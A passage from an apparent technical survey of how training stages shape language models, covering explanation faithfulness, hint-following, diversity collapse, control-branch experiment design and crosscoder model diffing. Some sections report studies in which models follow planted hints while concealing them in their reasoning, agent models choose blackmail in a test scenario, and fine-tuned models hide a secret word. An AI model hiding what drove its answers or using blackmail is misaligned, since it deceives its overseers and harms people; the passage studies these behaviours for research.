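where A is the predictor's accuracy and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, because they have removed 30 per cent of the predictor's errors.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. All 18 models in their main study scored between 11 and 37 per cent. They then ran the test on both sizes of Olmo 3, from the end of pretraining through RL. The score was flat or falling from pretraining to the released base, then rose through post-training, reaching 34.3 per cent in the 32B model after the extended RL run. The only post-training step that lowered the score was the extra SFT that turns the Think models' SFT checkpoint into the direct-answer Instruct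 models.

The rise in the faithfulness of explanations would be the same or smaller if measured from the end of pretraining instead of from the released base. The instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining apparently didn't improve it, although they help with mathematics.

The rise in post-training is harder to interpret. Mayne and colleagues used the base model without a chat template, so the step to SFT may include a change of format. The score also depends on consistency, because nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. By sampling Qwen3-32B many times, they estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. If post-training makes Olmo's answers more consistent, its score could rise even if its explanations don't improve. Mayne and colleagues say only that the Olmo result indicates post-training may help,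 and that other model families would have to confirm it.

### Following hints and hiding it

The hint study, whose base-model prompt appeared above, followed Olmo 3 32B through four checkpoints. The researchers put a wrong answer in a block of metadata before each question. They then measured how often the model chose that answer and how often, having chosen it, the model failed to acknowledge the hint in its reasoning. They used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, with 20 samples of each. The "net" column subtracts how often the model picks the same wrong answer with no hint:

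| Checkpoint | Chose the planted answer | Net of no-hint rate | Concealed it, among those that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pretrained" | 11% | +4 points | 78% |
| SFT | 19% | +19 points | 43% |
| DPO | 15% | +11 points | 57% |
| RL | 10% | +7 points | 51% |

The first row is weak evidence, as the researchers say, so the drop in concealment from 78 to 43 per cent may not reflect a large gain in openness during SFT. About 7 of the row's 11 points are answers that the model would have chosen anyway. Much of the "concealment" was also poor output from a text predictor rather than hiding. The model gave an answer with no reasoning, wrote the reasoning after the answer, or rambled for thousands of words without mentioning the metadata.

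That row's checkpoint is unclear, because the table labels it "pretrained" but the text calls it the base model. If it is the released base, it had already been trained on instruction data and reasoning traces.

The later rows are more useful, but their concealment percentages apply only to the cases in which the model took the hint, and those cases became rarer. Multiplying the concealment rate by the rate of taking the hint gives a rough estimate of concealed hint-following across all questions, which was about 8 per cent after SFT, 9 per cent after DPO and 5 per cent after RL. By this estimate, DPO made little difference and RL reduced concealed hint-following.

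The researchers also made the models answer without any written reasoning. In that setting, the net rate of following hints rose from 9 points after DPO to 19 after RL, while with reasoning it fell from 11 to 7. So whether RL made the model more or less resistant to hints depends on whether it reasons before answering.

The researchers kept only questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, and the base model's accuracy was the main limit on which questions qualified. This makes the comparison fair, because a model that can't answer a question on its own may be more likely to follow a hint. But the results may not apply to questions that were too hard for the base model.

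### Where output diversity disappears

Post-trained models tend to give more similar answers to a repeated question than base models do. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the released base, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories to code, they generated 16 responses with the same sampling settings. They removed the reasoning traces and compared the final answers with four measures. The main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of responses, computed from text embeddings.

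The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, straight from the base | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the steep loss of diversity during Think's SFT to its data, because two reasoning models wrote most of the responses. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources. The two lineages end with nearly the same diversity but lose it at different stages, so researchers studying Olmo 3 could conclude either that DPO causes the collapse or that SFT does, depending on the lineage they examine.

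The −38 in the table's Instruct row is measured from the base model, but Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base's diversity. Instruct SFT raised that figure to 62 per cent, a gain of 24 points. The −38 therefore combines the loss from Think's SFT with a partial recovery, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. Because the two lineages differ in their starting points as well as their data, comparing them can't show that the data alone caused the difference.

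Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model got 56 per cent of single attempts right and Think got 93 per cent, so Think's responses naturally contained fewer kinds of mistakes. When only correct answers were compared, less than 10 per cent of the loss of diversity remained on HumanEval, but 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. Story responses became much more similar in meaning but more varied in wording, so counting distinct phrases would have shown a rise in diversity.

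All these figures measure change from the released base model, which had already been through midtraining and long-context extension. If those stages had narrowed its answers, the study would miss that part of the loss. The base model's average distance was 0.32 and Think's was 0.12, a loss of about 62 per cent. If the end-of-pretraining checkpoint had scored 0.40, for example, the full loss would be 70 per cent. The stage1 and stage2 checkpoints are public, so testing them would only require generating and comparing more text.

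In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) studied the same phenomenon in Qwen3-14B with just two checkpoints. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into a single group of similar answers. This happened for 1.0 per cent of questions with the base model and 28.5 per cent with the instruct model. Liu concludes that this confirms the causal role of alignment.

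The comparison shows that something between the two checkpoints made the answers much more uniform, but not whether SFT, DPO or RL did it, or which data. It also doesn't show how much uniformity the base model had already picked up. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of the earlier Qwen2 models, and if it did the same for Qwen3, the full effect of that kind of data could be larger than 27.5 points.

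To locate the cause, Liu tested a different family, based on Mistral 7B, where the rate rose from 0.0 per cent in the base model to 1.5 per cent after SFT and 4.0 per cent after DPO. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO and not to SFT, but the increase after SFT was statistically significant. SFT also accounted for 30 per cent of the drop in average uncertainty about each next token, which fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. In Olmo 3 Think, SFT had by far the larger effect.

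The overall size of the effect also varies. Liu found a rate of 0.5 per cent in Tülu 3 after DPO and RL, compared with 28.5 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Liu's conclusion that severity depends on the training recipe fits these results better than the claim that DPO is to blame. The same conclusion applies to the three stage-by-stage studies above, which all used Olmo 3 and so share its two SFT teachers, preference data and midtraining mix.

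## Training control branches from a shared checkpoint

The checkpoints in an open release show at which stage a model changed, but rarely why, because a stage usually changes several things at once. To find the cause, a researcher can rerun the stage from its starting checkpoint with one thing altered and compare the two results.

Suppose θ is the shared checkpoint, T(θ) the branch that continues on the data under study, and C(θ) the control branch, which continues on something else. Both branches then go through the same post-training, S. For any measurement m, the effect of the data is

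m(S(T(θ))) − m(S(C(θ)))

Both branches share all training before the fork, so the starting checkpoint doesn't have to be a pure text predictor. If it had already been trained on instruction data, the comparison would still be fair, but it would measure the effect of adding more of it.

The steps are:

1. Start from the last checkpoint before the data under study arrived, and use the same optimizer state for every branch.
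2. Build the control's data from the studied branch's data by swapping out only the documents under test, each for neutral text with the same number of tokens. Leave the other documents in the same order.
3. Train every branch for the same number of tokens, with the same sequence length, learning rate schedule and rule for which tokens count towards the loss.
4. Give every branch the same post-training, with settings chosen in advance.
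5. Repeat the branches with other random seeds.
6. Run the same tests on every branch before and after post-training, and report the spread between seeds along with the difference.

The experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo 3's midtraining data comes close to this ideal because it changed almost nothing else. Most questions concern whole categories of data, which are harder to replace without changing other things.

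### One checkpoint, six endings

Lu and colleagues used this design in the experiment where DPO had different effects on six nearly identical copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken 49 billion tokens into pretraining. For their last 500 million tokens, two copies trained on differently filtered web text. The other four trained respectively on mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI models should behave, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies.

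A seventh branch went straight from the shared checkpoint to SFT. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after SFT | Points lost during DPO | Refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

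The safety text prevented 13.8 points of loss relative to the branch with no extra tokens, but only 8.2 relative to the web-text control. The other 5.6 points came from the additional training itself, and researchers using the shared checkpoint as the reference would have attributed them to the safety text.

Lu and colleagues report the 8.2-point difference between the losses during DPO, which measures how the safety text changed the effect of DPO. The finished models differ by 6.9 points (64.2 minus 57.3), which measures how the safety text changed the final model. This difference is smaller because the safety branch began DPO 1.3 points lower.

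The branches may have differed slightly after SFT. With three runs per branch, none differed significantly from the safety branch, but three of the five comparisons had p-values between 0.07 and 0.08. A test across all six branches gives F = 3.3, just above the 5 per cent threshold of about 3.1. Any such differences don't explain the result, because the safety branch refused slightly less than the web branch before DPO.

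Lu and colleagues ran extra branches to test other explanations. The safety corpus had only 219 million tokens, so the main branch went through it 2.3 times, but a branch that went through it once kept most of the protection. Two more branches trained on both the safety text and one of the web corpora, in opposite orders. The branch that ended with safety text lost an average of 20.9 points during DPO, and the one that ended with web text lost 35.9. Both used the same amount of safety text, so the difference came from the order.

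The writing about AI behavior contained more refusal language than the safety text but gave little protection overall, which counts against the idea that the model just memorized refusals. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because after DPO that branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). The experiment therefore shows that the last 500 million tokens matter, but it's weaker evidence that they have to be about safety. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests than the web branch did, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

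The design also needs a check for overlap between the added data and the tests. Lu and colleagues removed 196 of the 1,000 prompts in one of the three refusal tests because they overlapped with the safety text. Overlap favors only the branch that trained on the added data, so giving the branches identical post-training doesn't correct for it.

### Choosing the replacement text

The control has to train on something in place of the data under test, and each way of arranging this has a side effect.

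*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents about well-behaved AI systems make a model behave better. The baseline model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A second model trained on the same data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems make good choices, which added about 1 per cent to each stage. The test asked an "AI assistant" to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the second model chose it 9 per cent of the time.

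The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as those test questions. Tice and colleagues therefore also used a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, and the rate on those fell from 40 to 6 per cent. One per cent more tokens can hardly explain a change of that size. The average capability score over seven tests was 4 points lower than the baseline's. Adding documents also changed the order of all the others, which the researchers suggest may explain some of the movement in the capability scores.

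They also trained a model without most of the text about AI, by filtering out about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. To keep the total at 500 billion tokens, they resampled from the remaining documents, so some appeared more than once. This model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time.

To test timing, they trained one model with the same kind of synthetic documents during midtraining only, starting from the baseline's end-of-pretraining checkpoint, which is close to a true control-branch comparison. Another model got the documents in a short continuation after midtraining. The continuation added 1 billion tokens of training that the baseline did not get, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the model trained with synthetic documents throughout.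 The continuation used about a tenth as many synthetic documents, so late insertion looks efficient, but the comparison changes both the amount and the timing.

Replacing documents one for one with text of the same length keeps the token count equal across branches. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Qwen3-14B-Base. The branch being studied trained on synthetic documents meant to give the model a concern for animal welfare, mixed with an equal number of tokens of educational web text. The control replaced every synthetic document with more web text, so it trained on twice as much web text. If the extra web text improved the control's general ability, the comparison would make the synthetic documents look more harmful to general ability than they are.

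After the same post-training, the studied branch scored 46 out of 100 for showing the animal-welfare trait and the control scored 29. The studied branch also scored 92 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and the control scored 82. It's hard to see why documents about animal welfare would improve arithmetic by 10 points, so that gap is probably due to chance variation in training. It gives a rough idea of how large such variation can be, even though both GSM8K scores are averages over two seeds.

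Liu and colleagues used the most natural replacement, which is more of whatever the model was already training on. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens of web text, and at some point switched part of the stream to special data. The control stayed on web text to the end. They then gave each model SFT on a small dataset and measured its loss on held-out examples from it. In the table, negative changes are improvements over the control for the 1-billion-weight model, and the amounts of special data follow from the starting points and percentages they give:

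| Special data | Share of the mix | Special tokens | Loss on Python code | Loss on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | About 23 billion | −0.286 | −0.015 |
| Mathematics | 12% | About 10 billion | 0.000 | −0.091 |
| Instructions (FLAN) | 5% | About 2 billion | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knowledge and questions | 20% | About 9 billion | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Better web text | 20% | About 9 billion | +0.001 | +0.001 |

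Each row can be compared fairly with the control but not with the other rows, because Liu and colleagues had less of some kinds of data and started those mixes later to avoid repetition. They added code after about 13 billion tokens and instructions after about 84 billion. The FLAN result shows that 2 billion tokens of instructions near the end didn't help on these two tasks, but it is weak evidence about the effect of 23 billion starting near the beginning.

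In these experiments, the best proportion of code depended on when it entered training. A mix with 80 per cent code gave the best results when code entered early, but did much worse than one with 10 per cent when code entered after 105 billion tokens. A mix with 20 per cent code also beat a switch to pure code, but the mix began at 13 billion tokens and the switch at 83 billion, so that comparison alone can't separate the effect of the proportion from that of the starting point.

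Step 4 also requires deciding how to choose the post-training settings. An SFT learning rate chosen on the control may not suit the other branches, which gives the control a small advantage. Tuning each branch separately removes that advantage, but then the branches no longer have identical post-training. Liu and colleagues describe a search for each checkpoint in one part of their paper and a search on the web-only checkpoint in another. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it.

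### Using the starting checkpoint as the control

The control that needs the least compute is a branch with no extra training. Singhal and colleagues midtrained two Nemotron 3.5 models, then gave each midtrained model and its starting checkpoint identical SFT. For the smaller model, which has 30 billion weights, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software benchmark, from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent. On a version with several programming languages, the rate rose from 55.8 to 62.8 per cent.

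This comparison suits a developer deciding whether to add a midtraining stage. It can't show that the particular data caused the gain, because the midtrained model was also trained on 500 billion more tokens, with far more training on long sequences and a new learning rate schedule. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare midtraining with spending the same tokens on longer pretraining or SFT.

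An earlier experiment with the smaller model comes closer to isolating one factor. They midtrained it for 100 billion tokens with and without the agent traces, and then gave every version the same full SFT:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Midtrained without agent traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
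| Midtrained with agent traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the traces account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained. Measured against the starting checkpoint alone, the whole gain would seem to come from midtraining in general, although most of the midtraining data contributed little to this score. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, has only 89 tasks, and Singhal and colleagues describe it as noisy, so its 4.4-point drop without the traces may not reflect a real effect.

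### Why the branches need the same post-training

A difference between two base models can shrink, grow or reverse after both are trained into assistants. Tice and colleagues trained another model on documents about badly behaved AI systems. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, 6 points more than the baseline. After both models went through identical SFT and DPO, it chose that action less often than the baseline, so a comparison of only the base models would have predicted the wrong direction. They suggest that a model that has already learned about a bad behavior may be easier to train out of it.

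The measured gap between branches also depends on how much post-training they receive. After 33 billion tokens of SFT, the Nemotron model with 100 billion tokens of midtraining led its starting checkpoint by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.2 on the multilingual version. After 100 billion tokens of SFT, the leads were 3.8 and 3.7. Singhal and colleagues also tried measurements that need no SFT, such as how well a base model predicts held-out code. These improved with midtraining but didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to guide their decisions.

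Nutter and colleagues tested a larger pair of branches, which another group had released. Both were Nemotron models with 120 billion weights. One had midtrained on a mix of ordinary text and documents about the principles a model should follow, and the control on ordinary text alone. The test was a scenario in which a model acting as an agent has an opportunity to use blackmail:

| Stage | Principles branch | Control | Gap |
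|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| After SFT | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points |
| After RL | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points |

The figures before SFT come from the group that trained the models. The later figures rest on 400 samples per model, so sampling noise could explain the 5.5-point gap but not the 12.5-point gap. A researcher could report a near-complete effect, a doubtful one or a moderate one from the same pair of branches.

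Repeating post-training for every branch is expensive, and Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut called grafting. They take the difference between the weights of the two branches before post-training and add it to the post-trained control:

S(C(θ)) + T(θ) − C(θ)

The grafted model needs no further post-training, so it can test with little compute whether some documents push a model in the intended direction, but it doesn't reproduce the real branch closely. In the 14-billion-weight experiment, the grafted model scored 72 for the animal-welfare trait where the real branch scored 46, and 65 per cent on GSM8K where the real branch scored 92. In the blackmail scenario, its rates were 1.2 per cent after SFT and 0.2 per cent after RL, against about 32 per cent for the real branch at both stages. Grafting leaves out how post-training changes the data's effect, and in this case that change accounted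 for most of the effect.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two models trained the same way still turn out different. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 public base models, each with 1 billion weights, made from 25 pretraining datasets with three runs per dataset. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the data order. They post-trained each base model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts.

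The choice of dataset accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are rough, and the dataset's could be as low as 12 per cent. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points, while the dataset averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. As a result, comparing two datasets using one model from each reversed the order given by their six-model averages 23.4 per cent of the time.

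If single runs vary with a standard deviation s, the difference between two branches with n independent runs each has a standard error of

s√(2/n)

With s = 3.44, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points for one run per branch and 2.8 points for three. A difference should be at least about twice its standard error to be taken seriously, so a single pair of runs could establish only differences of about 10 points or more on this measure.

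Forking from a shared checkpoint removes the part of this variation that comes from separate pretraining runs. By the shares above, the post-training seed alone would still produce a spread of roughly 2 points, and the branch's own training adds more. Using the same seed for both branches doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the new versions behaved only slightly more like the original than models from other seeds did. Small differences in how GPUs carry out calculations are enough to change the course of training.

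Few of the branch experiments repeat the most important part, the training that differs between branches. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for SFT, DPO and testing, but all three shared one run of the 500 million tokens before SFT, so a chance effect from that stretch would appear in all of them. Liu and colleagues used five seeds, for SFT only. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford repeated runs, and the error bars on their misalignment scores show variation between eight ways of presenting the test questions, not between training runs.

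For their larger model, Singhal and colleagues report run-to-run variation of about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points on DeepSWE, a harder set of long programming tasks. With 280 billion tokens of midtraining, that model gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.0 on DeepSWE. Each comparison uses a single training run, so the variation they report probably comes from repeated testing and leaves out differences between training runs. The gain on DeepSWE is likely real, but the one on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise.

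If the budget allows only one extra run, a second control is a good use of it. The two controls differ only by chance, so the gap between them directly shows how large a difference the experiment can produce without a real effect.

### Cost and scope

Branching late in training saves compute. Midtraining and the long-context extension took only 150 billion of Olmo 3 7B's roughly 6.1 trillion tokens, so a researcher could rerun those two stages about 40 times with the compute for one full run. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, while Lu and colleagues trained their branches on two A100 GPUs at a time.

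Low cost usually means small models, early forks or light post-training:

| Study | Largest model the researchers branched and then post-trained | Where the branches start | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 49 billion tokens, in the main runs | 100,000 SFT examples, then 60,000 DPO pairs or RL on arithmetic |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 billion | About 13 to 105 billion tokens | SFT on 1,000 to 13,679 examples |
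| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 500 billion tokens, for the midtraining branch | 2.15 million SFT conversations, 270,000 DPO pairs |
| Nutter and colleagues | 14 billion | Released Qwen3 base model | 200,000 SFT examples |
| Singhal and colleagues | 120 billion, 12 billion active | Finished Nemotron base models | Up to 100 billion tokens of SFT |

Forking early can exaggerate an effect. Lu and colleagues repeated their main comparison from later checkpoints of the same model. The safety text prevented 9.1 points of refusal loss when they forked at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. These figures include the overlapping test prompts that they later removed. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so the true effect at that checkpoint may be zero. Researchers who want to apply a result to a finished model should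 fork near the end of pretraining and add data in the proportion that developers use.

These experiments also used less RL than large developers often do. Singhal and colleagues ran it for only 20 steps, and Tice and colleagues used none. A data effect that survives SFT and DPO could still disappear or grow during a long RL stage.

Even a large, well-repeated experiment shows only the effect of adding particular data to a particular checkpoint under particular post-training. It can't establish what happened in a commercial model whose data and training nobody outside the company has seen. For example, if a researcher added instruction data to an Olmo checkpoint and reproduced the odd behavior of the Qwen2.5-72B base model in the citation study, instruction data would become a more plausible explanation, but only Alibaba's own records could confirm that it was the cause in Qwen.

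## How the reference affects model diffing

Model diffing looks for internal differences between two related models, and it often produces a list of concepts that the finished model has and the reference lacks. The choice of reference affects that list as much as it affects a gain in test scores.

### How a crosscoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability researchers generally assume that a concept, such as a request for harmful instructions, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that only a few concepts are active at any one token. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, is a small network used to find these directions in two models at once.

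It takes both models' activations at the same layer, on the same text, and learns one dictionary for both. Each entry j has a strength fⱼ(x) at token x, which is usually zero, and a pair of directions, rⱼ for the reference and cⱼ for the chat model. The crosscoder rebuilds each activation h by adding up the directions of the active entries:

ĥ_ref(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) rⱼ + b_ref

ĥ_chat(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) cⱼ + b_chat

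where b_ref and b_chat are constants. Training minimizes

L = ‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖rⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing the two activations. The third, an L1 penalty, keeps few entries active by penalizing each one in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its directions. λ sets the size of the penalty.

If an entry helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its reference direction should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this to label the entries. They compute

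Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖rⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖rⱼ‖)]

and call an entry "chat-only" if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is below 0.1. So a chat-only entry is one whose reference direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. In a shared entry, the shorter direction is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one. Entries in between get no label.

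### Two ways a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the middle layer. The crosscoder trained with the loss above learned 3,176 chat-only entries, but most were artifacts of the L1 penalty. The researchers identified two causes of these artifacts.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the reference has. Suppose a concept has strength a in the chat model and b in the reference, and the penalty has weight λ. Minimizing the loss for that concept alone gives the two directions lengths of a − λ/2 and b − λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. With λ = 0.8, a concept at 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the reference gets lengths of 0.6 and 0. The crosscoder labels it chat-only, although the reference has it at 40 per cent of the chat model's strength.

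In latent decoupling, the reference has the concept that a chat-only entry represents, but other entries account for it. The penalty is the same for one shared entry with two directions of length 1 as for a chat-only entry and a base-only entry with one such direction each, so the loss doesn't favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

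To detect both problems, they use a method called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only entry, they find the multiplier β that makes the entry's chat direction fit the reference's activations best:

β_ref = the β that minimizes Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_ref(x)‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way and take the ratio ν = β_ref / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two artifacts apart, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activation. A shrunken concept would show up in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a decoupled one would show up in the part it did reconstruct.

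The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active entries across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer shrinks useful reference directions towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept between two entries, because each entry takes up one of the limited places. Most of the chat-only entries from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both checks.

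Minder and colleagues also tested whether the entries mattered for behavior. They added the chat directions of selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the next-token predictions came to the chat model's own. Adding every entry closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens measured. They also split the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Over those first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the other half only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking entries by Δ didn't identify the ones that mattered.

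About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only entries were active mainly on the chat template's special tokens, so their classification depends heavily on whether the reference was trained on the template. Olmo 3's developers removed the template from their midtraining data, so such entries would probably count as chat-only in a diff against Olmo 3 Base. NVIDIA's recipe for coding agents uses the template in midtraining, so the same entries could count as shared in a diff against a checkpoint trained that way.

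Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired method still can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that already existed but that chat training made active on different text.

The number of exclusive entries also depends on the design of the crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that the standard design favors shared entries, and that a direction almost never reaches a length of exactly zero. The paper tests a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive entries tend to be active on more text and to mix unrelated meanings. A comparison of two references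 should therefore use the same crosscoder design for both, and a longer list of new entries isn't necessarily more informative.

### Narrow fine-tunes

Training on a narrow topic may change only a few concepts that rarely appear in ordinary text. These add little to the reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder spends its capacity elsewhere. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

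L_Δ = ‖(h_fin − h_ref) − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (cⱼ − rⱼ)‖²

Here h_fin is the fine-tuned model's activation. The sum covers only the 80 per cent of entries set aside for differences, so the shared entries can't account for the change. About a tenth of the training tokens come from prompts that one of the two models has answered, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models trained to have quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word to conceal. The method recovered directions that controlled the trained behavior. It did about as well as a simpler technique from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which needs no dictionary. That technique takes the activation differences on the first few tokens of random text and adds them to the model, which then writes text resembling its fine-tuning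 data.

Kassem and colleagues call the starting model the "base", but several of the models they name, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B IT, were already chat models. Chat models like these are the right references for finding out what the narrow fine-tune changed. With an earlier reference, h_fin − h_ref would also include the changes from midtraining and chat training, which would probably fill the entries reserved for differences.

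They also add each direction they find to the starting model to see whether it produces the behavior there. This is a useful check on directions labeled "new", because if the behavior appears, fine-tuning may only have made an existing ability easier to trigger.

### One dictionary, two references

The invented numbers below are the average strengths of six concepts at three checkpoints of one model, on text where each concept is relevant. The example assumes that a crosscoder without artifacts finds all six and gives each direction a length equal to the concept's strength. The last two columns show the labels the rule gives when the assistant is compared with the released base and with the end-of-pretraining checkpoint, with Δ in brackets.

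| Concept | End of pretraining | Released base | Assistant | Label against released base | Label against end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Shared (0.50) | Shared (0.50) |
| An instruction to carry out | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Shared (0.55) | Chat-only (0.95) |
| A step in an algebra problem | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Shared (0.50) | Chat-only (0.95) |
| A fact from far back in a long document | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Shared (0.45) | Chat-only (0.94) |
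| An opinion to agree with | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.0 | None (0.78) | Chat-only (0.95) |
| A request to refuse | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Chat-only (0.95) | Chat-only (1.00) |

Diffing against the released base finds one new concept, refusal, while diffing against the earlier checkpoint finds five. Neither list matches what the model learned from the assistant-shaped data. The first leaves out instructions, which the model learned in midtraining, and the second includes algebra and long documents, which have nothing to do with becoming an assistant. In practice, diffing against the earlier checkpoint may also add entries that reflect only noise in its weights, because they were saved before annealing.

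The instruction and algebra rows are nearly identical, but comparing against a control branch that repeats midtraining without the instruction data could distinguish them. If that branch had strengths of 0.1 for instructions and 1.0 for algebra, only the instruction entry would count as new relative to it.

The shrinkage artifact can make matters worse. In the opinion row, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.8 would shrink the lengths from 0.45 and 1.0 to 0.05 and 0.6, raising Δ from 0.78 to 0.96. A concept that was already nearly half-formed in the released base would then count as new. This may be common in bases with mixed histories, because midtraining can leave partly learned versions of concepts that post-training teaches in full.

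To make such a table from real models, a researcher needs one dictionary covering all three checkpoints. Separate pairwise crosscoders each learn their own dictionary, so entry 2026 in one has no particular relation to entry 2026 in another. For this reason, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained a single crosscoder on a base model, a version of it after SFT and a version after RL. They scored each entry for each model by dividing the length of the entry's direction in that model by the total across all three.

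One study applied its methods to SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same data. SFT quickly produced many specialized entries, while RL stayed closer to the base. Because SFT and RL share a reference, the contrast between them is safer than a count of new entries for either. For example, if the Qwen bases had already trained on worked solutions, a reference without that training might show more new entries for both. Adding an end-of-pretraining checkpoint to the same design would make this detectable.

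### Diffs across training checkpoints

Several studies have trained crosscoders on series of pretraining checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did so for three models with about a billion weights each, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, using sets of two or three checkpoints and a dictionary of 16,384 entries. To compare the checkpoints, they measured how much each entry contributed to getting subject-verb agreement right, and divided that contribution into shares that add up to 1. These are four of the entries for Pythia:

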